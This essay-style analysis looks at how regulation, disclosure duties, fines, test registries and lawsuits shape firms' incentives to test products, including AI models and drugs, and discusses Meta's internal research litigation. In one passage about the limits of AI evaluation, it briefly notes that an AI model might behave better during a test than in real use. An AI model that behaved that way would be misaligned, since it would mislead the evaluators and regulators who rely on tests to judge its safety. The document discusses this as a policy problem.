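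If D equals the full harm, the developer tests exactly when the harm prevented outweighs the profit lost to delay. Strict liability had the same advantage in the market model. But if a dangerous model does $150 million of harm and its victims recover only a third, D is $50 million and testing leaves the developer $1.6 million worse off. The test would have been worth $14.4 million if the full harm were counted.

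### Who has to prove what

When there isn't enough evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses. Under the lenient rule, the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, so missing evidence helps the developer. Under the cautious rule, missing evidence hurts the developer, who has to show that the model is safe.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, wants AI developers to bear the burden of showing that their systems are safe (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). In 凤凰网's account of the interview, he says that convincing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI companies should have to do at least as much.

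Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as the combined power to require a firm to test its product and to decide from the results whether the firm may go ahead. They point out that the regulator probably has a higher bar for launching a product than the firm does, so firms have reason to test more and to follow the regulator's methods more closely. A firm that expects to bring many products to the same regulator also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

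In the example, the cautious rule also gives the developer a reason to find a good test. If a test caught only half of dangerous models, a model that passed it would still have a 12 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too high for release. The developer would have to pay for a better test or wait.

This incentive weakens once the firm has its approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The manufacturers had made 85 commitments to run further studies after approval, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of them. Some of the delays may have had innocent causes, such as trouble finding patients. But a company whose drug is already on sale is in the same position as the developer under the lenient rule, because it has little to gain from good results and could lose its product if the results are bad.

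Among 1,000 tested models, the cautious rule delays 80 safe ones because of false alarms and still lets 40 dangerous ones through. If no adequate test exists, all 1,000 have to wait, including the 800 that are safe. The example assumes that everyone can agree on a figure such as 20 percent. Drug regulators can often estimate the risks they care about, because researchers have studied harms such as liver damage for decades. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can do the same for AI, where some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined.

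They also doubt that AI tests are good enough to support the decision. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is biased towards problems that people have already thought of. Similarly, the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model might also behave better during a test than in use. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) likewise finds that frontier AI has exposed the limits of today's testing systems. If tests are poor, a cautious rule may mostly reward developers for passing them.

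Another difficulty is deciding what an approval would cover. Developers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after a regulator has approved it, and either change can make it more dangerous. If the changed model doesn't need new approval, its developer again has little reason to test it, but requiring approval for every small change could be enormously expensive. Some dangers also arise before release, since thieves could steal a model while the regulator is still deciding.

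One proposal would require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally wary of new AI regulation, asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. These questions also matter for incentives, because a developer can't work out what a test is worth until it knows what result it needs.

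US developers currently face this uncertainty. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes a licensing system whose framework the government hadn't published by mid-October 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC in July that the government doesn't approve companies' AI releases, but CNBC's sources said it was deciding who could use the newest models.

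An uncertain rule may still encourage testing. Suppose the developer in the example must decide whether to test before it knows which rule it will face, and it thinks the chance of the cautious rule rather than the lenient one is r. The test is then worth −9.6 + 40r million dollars, which is positive if r is more than 24 percent. The developer has $40 million to gain if it turns out to need a pass, so even a modest chance of a cautious regulator can outweigh the expected loss from a failure.

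Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval rules can work for AI, and they expect better tests and experience with other regulation to help. Their objections mostly concern what approval would cost and whether it would catch the real dangers. Even if those objections are right, a developer that can't release an untested model still has a strong reason to test it.

### What outsiders can infer from a refusal

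A lenient rule might work better than the example suggests if outsiders took a developer's refusal of a free test as a sign of danger, because the developer might then lose its permission to release. Polinsky and Shavell describe this inference in a footnote about buyers who distrust untested firms, but it applies only if firms start with different beliefs about their own products.

The developer in the example has no private information. It refuses the test because it expects to lose money by testing, and outsiders can do the same calculation. A developer with a perfectly safe model would refuse for the same reason, so outsiders learn nothing from the refusal.

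Suppose instead that a third of developers are worried and privately see a 40 percent chance of danger, while the rest are confident and see a 10 percent chance. Outsiders can't tell which developers are which, so they start from the average, which is still 20 percent. Kartik and colleagues prove that in a case like this, each side expects a test to move the other's belief towards its own. A worried developer expects a test to raise outsiders' belief to 28.6 percent on average, and a confident one expects it to lower their belief to 15.7 percent.

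If profit falls linearly as outsiders' estimate of the danger rises, as in the first row of the table, confident developers gain by testing. Outsiders then suspect that a developer that refuses is worried, and put the chance of danger at 40 percent. The worried developer would earn $60 million by refusing and an average of $71.4 million by testing alongside the others, so it tests too. It expects the result to hurt its reputation, but refusing would hurt it more. In Kartik and colleagues' model, which also has a linear payoff, every firm takes a free test.

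If a test costs money, making it more accurate can discourage firms from taking it. Suppose the test costs $5 million. The worried developer still takes the imperfect test, because its model might pass even if it is dangerous, and outsiders would then group the developer with confident ones. A perfect test would remove that benefit. The worried developer would then average $60 million before paying for the test, which is no more than it gets by refusing, so it would refuse. Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that fewer firms choose to take a test as it becomes more informative. They add that a monopolist selling a single test would make the most money from one that revealed nothing.

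The lenient rule is less sensitive to suspicion. Even if outsiders know that every developer that refuses is worried, they put the danger at 40 percent, below the 50 percent cut-off, so the developer keeps its permission and its $100 million. Confident developers have no reason to test either, because they can't earn more than that.

Suspicion matters more if it can push a developer over the cut-off. Suppose a fifth of developers see a 60 percent chance of danger and the rest see 10 percent, so the average is again 20 percent. Either universal testing or no testing can then sustain itself, depending on what outsiders expect. If they expect everyone to test, they will take a refusal as a sign of a worried developer and the regulator will block the model, so every developer prefers to test. If they expect nobody to test, their estimate of the danger from an untested model stays at 20 percent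 and the regulator allows it, so no developer tests.

Bar-Gill and Porat find something similar in their model of house sales, where profit doesn't depend on a cut-off. If buyers think few owners get surveys, a house without one sells for a good price, so few owners bother. More owners get surveys when buyers think most owners do, because buyers then pay less for a house without one. This suggests that a regulator or an industry could encourage testing by making it normal, so that a refusal stood out.

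But a refusal is informative only if outsiders know that the test was cheap. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, every owner pays the same publicly known price for a survey. When they let the cost vary and hide it from buyers, buyers can't tell owners who suspect a problem from owners of good houses who face high costs. If 100 worried developers refuse a test along with 100 confident ones that can't spare the staff, outsiders should put the danger at 25 percent, rather than the 40 percent they would assume if only the worried ones refused. Outsiders often find it hard to judge what an AI evaluation costs, since it could take an afternoon with a standard set of questions or weeks of work by specialists.

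Outsiders also have to notice that the test is missing. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies can't easily conceal whether they have run a trial, because they must register the drugs they study and because hospitals and outside scientists take part. An AI developer can test in private, and a regulator may not even know that a model exists. Readers can also miss a gap in a long published report, because they have to think of the test that isn't there. A standard list of tests would make gaps easier to see, at least for the dangers on the list.

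Finally, outsiders need some reason to think that the developer had suspicions. A developer that has worked with a model for months probably knows more about it than outsiders do, but they can't tell whether that knowledge is reassuring. Bar-Gill and Porat consider holding sellers responsible if they negligently stayed uninformed. In theory this would produce the right amount of investigation, but a court would have to know how worried each seller had been, which it usually can't find out.

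Their alternative is to let a buyer cancel the sale whenever a serious defect comes to light, whether or not the seller knew about it. Owners then can't profit from ignorance, and in the model they investigate exactly as much as they should. Buyers don't have to guess why a survey is missing. The drawback is that sellers also bear the cost of defects that no survey could have found.

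## How inspections, fines and the choice of test change the incentive

The calculations so far apply to a firm that either obeys a disclosure duty or doesn't have one. Real firms can also run a test and hide a result they dislike, hoping nobody finds out. A 2007 US law requires companies to post the results of clinical trials within a year and allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. Campaigners complain that the FDA rarely imposes these fines, and they want stricter enforcement. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018) worked out that stricter enforcement can make firms more honest about their results but also lead them to test less.

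### Hiding a result from inspectors

In the model, the firm and the public start with the same belief about whether a product is safe. The firm can pay for a test, which either reveals the truth or comes back inconclusive. The firm can hide the result but can't forge it. If it publishes nothing, the public can't tell whether it hid a bad result, got an inconclusive one or never tested.

An agency then inspects the product. Inspectors never judge a safe product harmful, and they detect some of the harmful ones. When they find harm, they also learn whether the firm knew about it, and the agency fines the firm only if it knew. A firm that never tested therefore can't be fined.

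If 40 of 100 drugs are safe and a test gives a clear answer 60 percent of the time, testing them all will show that 24 are safe and 36 are harmful, and leave 40 inconclusive. If firms hide the 36 bad results, the public sees 76 drugs without a published result, and only 16 of those (21 percent) are safe. If firms publish everything, only the 40 inconclusive drugs lack a clear result, and 40 percent of them are safe. Dahm and colleagues call this the scepticism effect: the more the public suspects firms of hiding results, the less it trusts a drug with no published result.

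Inspections make the public trust a firm's silence more. This is called the confidence effect. If firms are honest and inspectors find 34 percent of the harmful drugs, about 8 of the 24 harmful drugs leave the inconclusive group, and half of the drugs still in the group are safe.

Stricter enforcement therefore makes silence more profitable, including for firms that are silent because they never tested. This is one source of what Dahm and colleagues call the disincentive effect. The other is the fine itself, which a firm that plans to hide bad results can avoid by not testing.

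A firm with a bad result earns nothing if it publishes. If it hides the result, it either keeps its sales or pays the fine, so it publishes when

ρ × F ≥ (1 − ρ) × π(b)

Here ρ is the chance that inspectors find the harm, F is the fine, and π(b) is what a silent firm earns when the public puts the chance of safety at b. A higher fine always favors honesty, but more inspections may not, because they also raise b, which makes successful concealment more profitable. In one of the paper's examples, profit rises with the cube of b. If a fifth of products are safe and a proven safe product earns $100 million, the fine needed to keep firms honest is $3.7 million when inspectors find half the harmful products and $4.3 million when they find 80 percent.

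Even when enforcement is too weak to make firms honest, tightening it still reduces testing. Once firms are honest, raising the fine further has no effect because no firm pays it. More inspections can still reduce testing if profits rise steeply enough with public trust.

A firm that must publish every result will test only if an untested product would earn less than the earnings of a proven safe one multiplied by the probability that the product is safe. The developer facing a lenient regulator in the last section didn't meet this condition, because its untested model earned as much as one that had passed. Drug companies may meet it. Dahm and colleagues cite research in which the most successful tenth of new drugs produced 52 percent of the total value, which suggests that the market's rewards rise very steeply with quality.

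### Why the largest fine need not be best

Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the cheapest way to deter an offense is to set the largest possible fine and inspect rarely, because a higher fine lets the government spend less on inspections without weakening deterrence. Dahm and colleagues show that this advice can fail for disclosure rules, because inspections also give buyers information.

Their example uses the drug with a 40 percent chance of being safe and assumes the firm can test it for free. The firm earns 500 from each sale and has two possible buyers, who each gain 500 from a safe drug. A harmful drug brings the same gain but also costs buyer A 900 and buyer B 1,400, so A buys if the chance of safety is at least 44 percent, and B if it is at least 64 percent. Finding all the harmful drugs would cost the agency 450, and finding a tenth of them 45.

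| Harmful drugs that inspectors find | Fine | Who buys without a test result | What the firm does | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nobody | Tests, hides bad results | 480 |
| 9% | 5,000 | Nobody | Tests, publishes everything | 439 |
| 34% | 990 | A | Tests, publishes everything | 505 |
| 63% | 300 | A and B | Doesn't test | About 450 |

The fine of 5,000 makes the firm honest, but inspections are too rare to persuade anyone to buy without proof of safety. Nobody bought without proof before either, so the agency's spending achieves nothing. With the fine of 990, inspections are frequent enough for A to trust a drug that has no test result.

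The firm is then only just willing to test. A good result would win B as a customer, and a bad one would lose A. The bad result is more likely, but in a third of those cases the firm would have lost A even without testing, because inspectors would have found the harm. With still more inspections, both buyers trust an untested drug, so the firm has nothing to gain from a test.

Dahm and colleagues then add a second firm facing the same inspections and fines. Its one customer, C, buys only if the drug has at least a 51 percent chance of being safe. Under the 990 fine, C's confidence falls just short of that without proof, so the firm tests. In the paper's account, this firm hides its bad results, but this does no harm because C won't buy without a good one. Total welfare is 1,227. If the agency raises the fine to 1,000 and finds 36 percent of harmful drugs, C starts buying without proof, the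 second firm stops testing, and total welfare falls to 933. A very large fine with few inspections would give 1,161.

This example shows only that the largest fine can be the wrong choice. It depends on narrow margins, such as C's threshold of 51 percent, and Dahm and colleagues say that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they tried. The confidence effect disappears if inspectors are as good at proving a product safe as at proving it harmful.

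The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studied a seller who has to compensate buyers if they catch him hiding what he knew. In his model, the seller disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of being caught went up. This happens because buyers who expect compensation are willing to pay a silent seller more, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) explain in *Damages and Materiality*. If buyers pay $60 for something the seller knows is worth $50, and he has to refund half the difference, he comes out $5 ahead even if they always catch him.

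Gietzmann and Ostaszewski find that this needn't hold over time. In their model, news reaches a firm at random moments between compulsory reports, and investors value the firm less the longer it stays silent. Higher damages can then lead managers to start disclosing everything, provided the law also sets a suitable minimum loss for investors' claims.

### Firms that choose their own test

The firms in these models can only choose whether to run a single test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) lets a seller choose among many tests. Sellers and buyers start with the same information. Any test may fail to produce a result, so a seller with a bad result can pretend there was none. Buyers learn which test a seller ran only if the seller shows them the result.

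The 600 firms from the first section again have products worth $90, $60 or $30, with 200 firms at each value, but now every firm tests and half the tests produce no result. A firm can choose a full test that measures the exact value, an easy test that certifies a value of at least $60, or a hard test that certifies a value of $90.

| Test | Price with a good result | Price with no result | Uncertainty removed |
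|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $90 or $60 | $52.50 | 31% |
| Easy pass/fail | $75 | $52.50 | 19% |
| Hard pass/fail | $90 | $54 | 30% |

The last column gives the fall in the average squared gap between a product's price and its true value, the measure DeMarzo and colleagues use.

If buyers expect the hard test, they pay $54 for a product with no result, and a firm that runs that test gets $60 on average. A firm that secretly switches to the easy test averages $61, because it passes more often and still gets $54 when it shows no result. If buyers expect the easy test, they pay only $52.50 for a product with no result, and a firm that switches to the hard test averages $58.75. Firms therefore settle on a test for which buyers pay as little as possible when no result is shown. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle and prove that it holds for any set of tests.

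The full test and the pass/fail test are equally good for a firm, because the same firms stay silent with either. The full test also tells $90 products apart from $60 ones, but this would raise some prices and lower others by the same amount on average. If the pass/fail test is slightly cheaper or more likely to produce a result, firms will choose it, and buyers will learn less.

The principle rules out some bad tests. If two tests cost the same, firms prefer the one that is more accurate and more likely to give an answer. But they set the pass mark too low. With the easy test, a product worth $60 sells for $75, or $15 too much. If it failed the hard test instead, it would sell for $54, only $6 too little. If a regulator banned the easy certificate and the full test's $60 grade, firms would be left with the hard test, from which buyers would learn almost as much as from the full one.

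A higher standard also makes silence less damaging, since it raises the price of a product with no result from $52.50 to $54. If testing costs money, some firms will stop testing. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that a small increase in the standard still leaves buyers better informed on balance, and it saves the cost of some tests. A large increase carries no such guarantee, because buyers would learn very little from a standard that almost no product could meet.

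Letting an outside certifier set the standard has a similar drawback. In one numerical example, a certifier with no competitors sets a somewhat higher pass mark than sellers would choose, but it also charges a fee, and the share of sellers who take the test falls from 47 percent to 30 percent.

Firms choose even easier tests if their profits follow the concave curve in the last section, where small doubts cost little and large ones cost a lot. Firms with private information may choose different tests from one another. DeMarzo and colleagues describe a case in which sellers with good private news pick harder tests to set themselves apart, so an easy test is itself a bad sign. All these results assume that buyers who see a pass know exactly how hard the test was. If buyers know only the test's name, they can't tell how easy it was, and a firm could weaken it without losing anything.

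### When secrecy leads to more testing

In the example with 600 firms, testing leaves the average price at $60. When tests cost money, firms would be better off if they could all promise not to run any. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds the same problem in a model where a seller can design its own test. The seller would like to commit to not testing, but if buyers can't see whether it has tested and testing is cheap enough, it tests anyway, and buyers benefit.

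In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2022) considers a regulator that must decide whether to keep a product on the market. The company can run free tests until a deadline. Both want to keep a safe product and withdraw a dangerous one, but the regulator demands more certainty that the product is safe. If the regulator can watch the tests, the company may stop testing once one more disappointing result would lead the regulator to withdraw the product.

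In a simplified version, 100 drugs are on the market and 80 of them are safe. Testing would prove 70 of the safe drugs safe and 10 of the dangerous ones dangerous. Results for the other 20, half of which are safe, would be worrying but inconclusive. The regulator keeps a drug on the market if it is at least 70 percent likely to be safe, while the company would keep it if that likelihood were at least 30 percent.

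Without tests, all 100 drugs stay on sale. If the company tested and the regulator saw the results, the regulator would withdraw the 10 drugs that are certainly dangerous and the 20 doubtful ones. The company would be glad to withdraw the 10, but it considers losing the 20 worse than keeping the 10 on sale, so it doesn't test.

If the company can test in secret, it tests everything, reports the 10 dangerous drugs and says nothing about the rest. The regulator knows that the company would have reported clear proof of danger, so it estimates that 89 percent of the unreported drugs are safe and leaves them on the market. The 10 dangerous drugs come off the market, and both the company and the regulator are better off than with no tests.

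Whether hidden testing helps both sides depends on how far apart their standards are. A company that wanted a 45 percent chance of safety would be willing to test openly, and the regulator would then get all 20 dangerous drugs off the market. Secrecy would let that company keep selling the doubtful ones, leaving the regulator worse off. In this example, hidden testing helps both sides only if the company's standard is below one third. Herresthal proves more generally that hidden testing can make both sides better off if the company's standard is low enough and the regulator is already inclined to keep the product on the market.

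If the regulator is inclined to withdraw the product, the company has to test it to keep it on the market, and will test openly. The cautious rule gave an AI developer the same incentive.

The regulator can do better than complete secrecy, because the low-standard company would still be just willing to test if the regulator saw its results three times out of four. Herresthal's conclusion is therefore similar to that of Dahm and colleagues, that a regulator may learn more if it doesn't see everything. But her result holds only if the company would withdraw a product once it had proof of danger, perhaps because it fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation. If the company would keep selling regardless, the regulator gains nothing from secrecy.

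### What a test mandate leaves to the firm

Under a test mandate, a firm can no longer stay ignorant by not testing. If the test always gives an answer, the mandate also restores unraveling, because everyone knows the firm has a result and will take silence as a sign that it is bad. If the test is often inconclusive, a silent firm can again claim that it has no result to disclose.

The firm may also be able to choose a test that can't hurt it. Suppose the law requires the developer under the last section's lenient rule to test, but lets it pick the test. The developer earlier refused a test that caught 80 percent of dangerous models, and it now picks one that catches only 30 percent. Both tests wrongly flag 10 percent of safe models.

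A model that fails this test has a 43 percent chance of being dangerous. The regulator blocks a release only when that chance is above 50 percent, so the developer can publish the failure and still release the model. It loses nothing by obeying the test mandate and the disclosure duty. The same is true of any test that catches fewer than 40 percent of dangerous models.

A regulator that can judge the design of a test can forbid weak tests by setting a minimum standard. The effort a firm puts into testing is harder to control. Two teams can follow the same written procedure, and the one that tries harder will find more problems. If the regulator can't see the difference, the firm decides how hard to try, and the same incentives that led it to avoid testing now lead it to test badly. Approval rules and liability have an advantage because they can make the firm want a test that works.

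Even an honest test may cost a firm more than it brings in. Golding's Federal Trade Commission paper gives an example, scaled up here from fractions to whole dollars. A firm can spend $1 to make its product worth $16 more on average, but buyers can't see the improvement, so the firm needs a test to prove it. The test costs $13 and gives a result three times out of four. The firm could expect to recover only $12 of the $14 it would spend, so it neither improves the product nor tests it, although society would gain $2 if it did both.

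If the law makes every firm test, the $13 is no longer a reason to hold back. Improving the product costs $1 more and brings in $12, so every firm does it, and society is $2 better off per product. But if the test costs $16, the mandate leaves society $1 worse off. Golding suggests a government could subsidize testing instead of requiring it.

The benefit in his example comes from better products, and firms improve their products only because the test is likely to show the improvement. If the test gave a result one time in 20, an improvement that cost $1 would bring the firm about 80 cents. No firm would make the improvement, and the money spent on testing would be wasted.

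### What a public registry can reveal

Regulators can also make testing visible. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2009) compares two ways of doing this for clinical trials. A registry records that a trial has begun, and a results database contains what the trial found. A company with nothing to publish may have run no trial or an inconclusive one. A registry lets it prove that it ran no trial, and a results database lets it prove that its trial was inconclusive.

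The table shows what a test is worth to the company under each arrangement. As before, the drug has a 40 percent chance of being safe, and a trial gives an answer 60 percent of the time. Profits follow the convex curve from the last section, so a drug proven safe earns $100 million, and an untested drug earns $16 million if nobody suspects the company of hiding a bad result. Where the public can't see whether a trial took place, it assumes the company ran one.

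| Arrangement | What the public concludes if it sees no result | Value of a trial to the company |
|---|---|---|
| No registry or database | No trial, an inconclusive one or a bad one | $22.9 million |
| Compulsory registry | If a trial is registered, it was inconclusive or bad | $11.4 million |
| Compulsory registry and voluntary database | If a trial is registered, it was bad | $14.4 million |
| Voluntary database only | There was a trial and it was bad | $30.4 million |

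A voluntary registry would change nothing, because companies wouldn't register their trials. A company that registered a trial and then published no good results would look suspicious.

A compulsory registry halves the value of a trial because companies that don't run one can prove that they haven't. An untested drug then earns $16 million, rather than the $4.4 million it would earn if the company were suspected of testing it and hiding the result. Companies that do run a trial can still hide bad results by claiming that it was inconclusive.

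The database stops companies from passing off a bad result as inconclusive. A company with a truly inconclusive trial will post the details to clear itself, so the public can assume that a registered trial without posted results went badly. Everyone then knows what every trial found, but companies still run fewer trials than they would without any rules. If profits rose in a straight line with the public's belief, a trial would be worth nothing to the company under either version of the compulsory registry.

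On these figures the database works best alone, because a company that posts nothing looks as bad as one with a failed trial. But this requires readers to work out whether the company would have found a trial worthwhile, which means knowing the drug's prospects, the quality of the trial and the profits at stake. A committee that decides which drugs an insurer will cover might manage that, but a busy doctor probably won't.

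If readers assume that no trial took place when none is reported, a voluntary database has no effect. A trial is still worth $20.2 million to the company, and the public still hears only about successes. A compulsory registry would make reporting honest but lower the value of a trial to $14.4 million. The company would still run a trial costing $10 million, and the public would learn more from it, but it wouldn't run one costing $18 million, so the public would learn nothing.

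Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to combining a registry with a database, because this mostly deters trials of drugs whose quality is already fairly certain. It would also discourage "seeding trials", which companies run to get doctors used to prescribing a drug rather than to learn anything.

Governments have been moving towards compulsory registration of medicine trials. New UK rules for these trials took effect on 28 April 2026, and according to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*, public registration makes it easy to identify trials carried out in the country.

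The models differ on how much harm a registry could do. Herresthal's model suggests that a registry improves decisions when a company's safety standard is close to the regulator's and worsens them when the two are far apart. Dahm and colleagues assume the company initially knows no more than the public, so an empty registry entry doesn't count against it. If outsiders think the company knows more than they do, an empty entry could count against it and give it a reason to test. Refusing a test could have the same effect, as the last section explained.

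## Lawsuits, internal research and the written record

A company that keeps a study from the public may still have to hand it to someone who sues. In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal studies, emails and chat messages. Discovery works like a disclosure rule that applies only once there is a dispute. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve the documents it has, but it doesn't have to investigate further.

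Many injury claims rest on negligence, and an internal record that the company knew of a danger helps show that it should have taken more care. Such a record may also lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation.

### How one email can push a company both ways

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such records make companies more careful, because ignoring a documented danger is risky. They call this the 7D effect, after the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". An earlier post, *The 6D effect*, argues that a single email from an employee can have this effect. Its examples include the Ford Pinto, a car with a vulnerable fuel system. Ford was held liable for a fatal crash in a 1981 case where the evidence showed its leaders had ignored warnings.

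A company can also respond by not creating the record. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later help the other side in court. They expect companies to suppress documentation unless the law requires it.

Both effects can arise at once. Suppose, for example, that a product has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will do $100 million of harm unless the company spends $50 million to fix it. A free study would show whether the product is dangerous.

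If the company never studies the product, its victims have a 30 percent chance of winning compensation, so a dangerous product costs the company $30 million on average. If it finds the danger and does nothing, its own documents raise the victims' chance to 90 percent and the jury doubles the award. That would cost $180 million on average, so a company that knows about the danger will pay for the fix.

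But the company can anticipate this. It expects to pay $10 million if it runs the study (a 20 percent chance of a $50 million fix) and $6 million if it doesn't, so it turns down a free study, even though fixing a dangerous product would prevent $100 million of harm for $50 million.

Keeping the study secret wouldn't solve the problem. A company that found the danger but could hide the study from the court would still expect to pay only $30 million in damages, so it wouldn't spend $50 million on the fix. The risk that the study will come out in court gives the company a reason to fix a danger it knows about, but it also discourages the company from running the study.

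Advice to write carefully can also be meant to prevent misunderstandings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice point out in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, that lawyers review drafts so that one employee's speculation doesn't read like the company's conclusion. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" may be wrong about both the law and the product. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a lawyer is correcting a careless sentence or removing an accurate one.

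The law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a company being sued can present its tests as proof of reasonable care, but that plaintiffs can use the same record to show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew the risk.

In a lawsuit over his death, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. If juries reward companies for good testing, the example leaves out a reason for developers to test.

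### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has faced this problem. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked some of its internal research to the Wall Street Journal. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Documents given to Congress described how Meta tightened its rules for research on sensitive topics, such as children, after the 2021 leak. Meta rejected the allegations and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. The researchers' testimony is not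 a court finding, but if it is accurate, some of this was strategic ignorance.

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties. Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that the jurors found the company had misled teenagers about keeping them safe from sexual exploitation. A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child.

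The Los Angeles jurors voted 10 to 2 that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). The woman's lawyers said evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. Meta denied the allegations, said teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and promised to appeal both verdicts. YouTube also said it would appeal.

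These verdicts concern what the companies knew, so they aren't evidence of strategic ignorance. Other companies may still conclude from them that having internal research is a legal risk. But avoiding research wouldn't have kept Meta out of court altogether. In New Mexico, state investigators built their case by going undercover on Meta's platforms, the Inquirer reports.

### Whether a lawyer's advice about research is confidential

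Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its legal advice confidential, even in discovery. It doesn't cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud, and some courts extend this exception to other serious misconduct. In several lawsuits against Meta, judges had to decide whether privilege protected staff messages about lawyers' advice on research.

The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when related lawsuits were already under way. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation on harmful content to executives.

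In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta couldn't withhold the documents. She found probable cause to believe Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but said she wasn't deciding whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

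According to the Chamber and NetChoice, two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents in January 2026. The state court in Los Angeles held that privilege covers advice about the direction of a client's future research and whether to publish it, provided the client doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in the litigation. Under that ruling, the other side can point out that a company didn't publish its research, but it can't see the legal advice behind that decision.

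Attorney-client privilege makes strategic ignorance harder to prove, because the best evidence of why a company skipped a study may be a lawyer's message that the company can withhold from the court.

The federal magistrate judge relied on the fact that Meta had kept earlier versions of the documents. According to *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026), a lawyer's account of the ruling, the judge reasoned that nobody had destroyed evidence if the plaintiffs could compare the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. He ordered Meta to produce them. That remedy works well for a deleted sentence, but it can't recover what a study would have found if lawyers hadn't redesigned it.

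Meta asked the District of Columbia's highest court to set aside Williams's orders, and lost in July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court said it would step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the fraud finding. That test is hard to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the court fully agreed with Williams.

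In August, during a trial in Oakland of claims by 29 states, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers overruled the magistrate judge and let the states show the jury an unredacted chat from July 2023. She said the redacted parts contained business advice, which privilege doesn't protect. MLex (2026) reported that the employees in the chat complained that lawyers were cutting data from slides for Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. The data included a finding that teenagers saw content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate.

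One employee guessed that the lawyers didn't want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. Another wrote that the aim was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the stories based on Haugen's leak. Both employees were interpreting the lawyers' motives. Mosseri testified that he hadn't known about the chat and had never encouraged people to bring him less information. Francesco Fogu, a design director, said that his team had moved material from the start of the slides to later in the presentation, and that the meeting led to new protections for teenagers.

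The next day, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The Oakland trial therefore ended without a finding on whether the lawyers had kept executives uninformed. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal but raised concerns about how Meta had handled privilege.

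### When ignorance is no defense

Courts have several ways to hold a company responsible for what it didn't find out. One is constructive knowledge, where the court treats a company as if it knew what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. Ramakrishnan cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case, Lance v. Wyeth, in which the court said a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug with "actual or constructive knowledge" that the drug is too harmful for anyone to use.

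Manufacturers also have a duty to test. In Borel v. Fibreboard, a 1973 asbestos case, a US appeals court held that manufacturers must test their products and are expected to know what an expert in their field would know. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US product liability law, likewise treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal.

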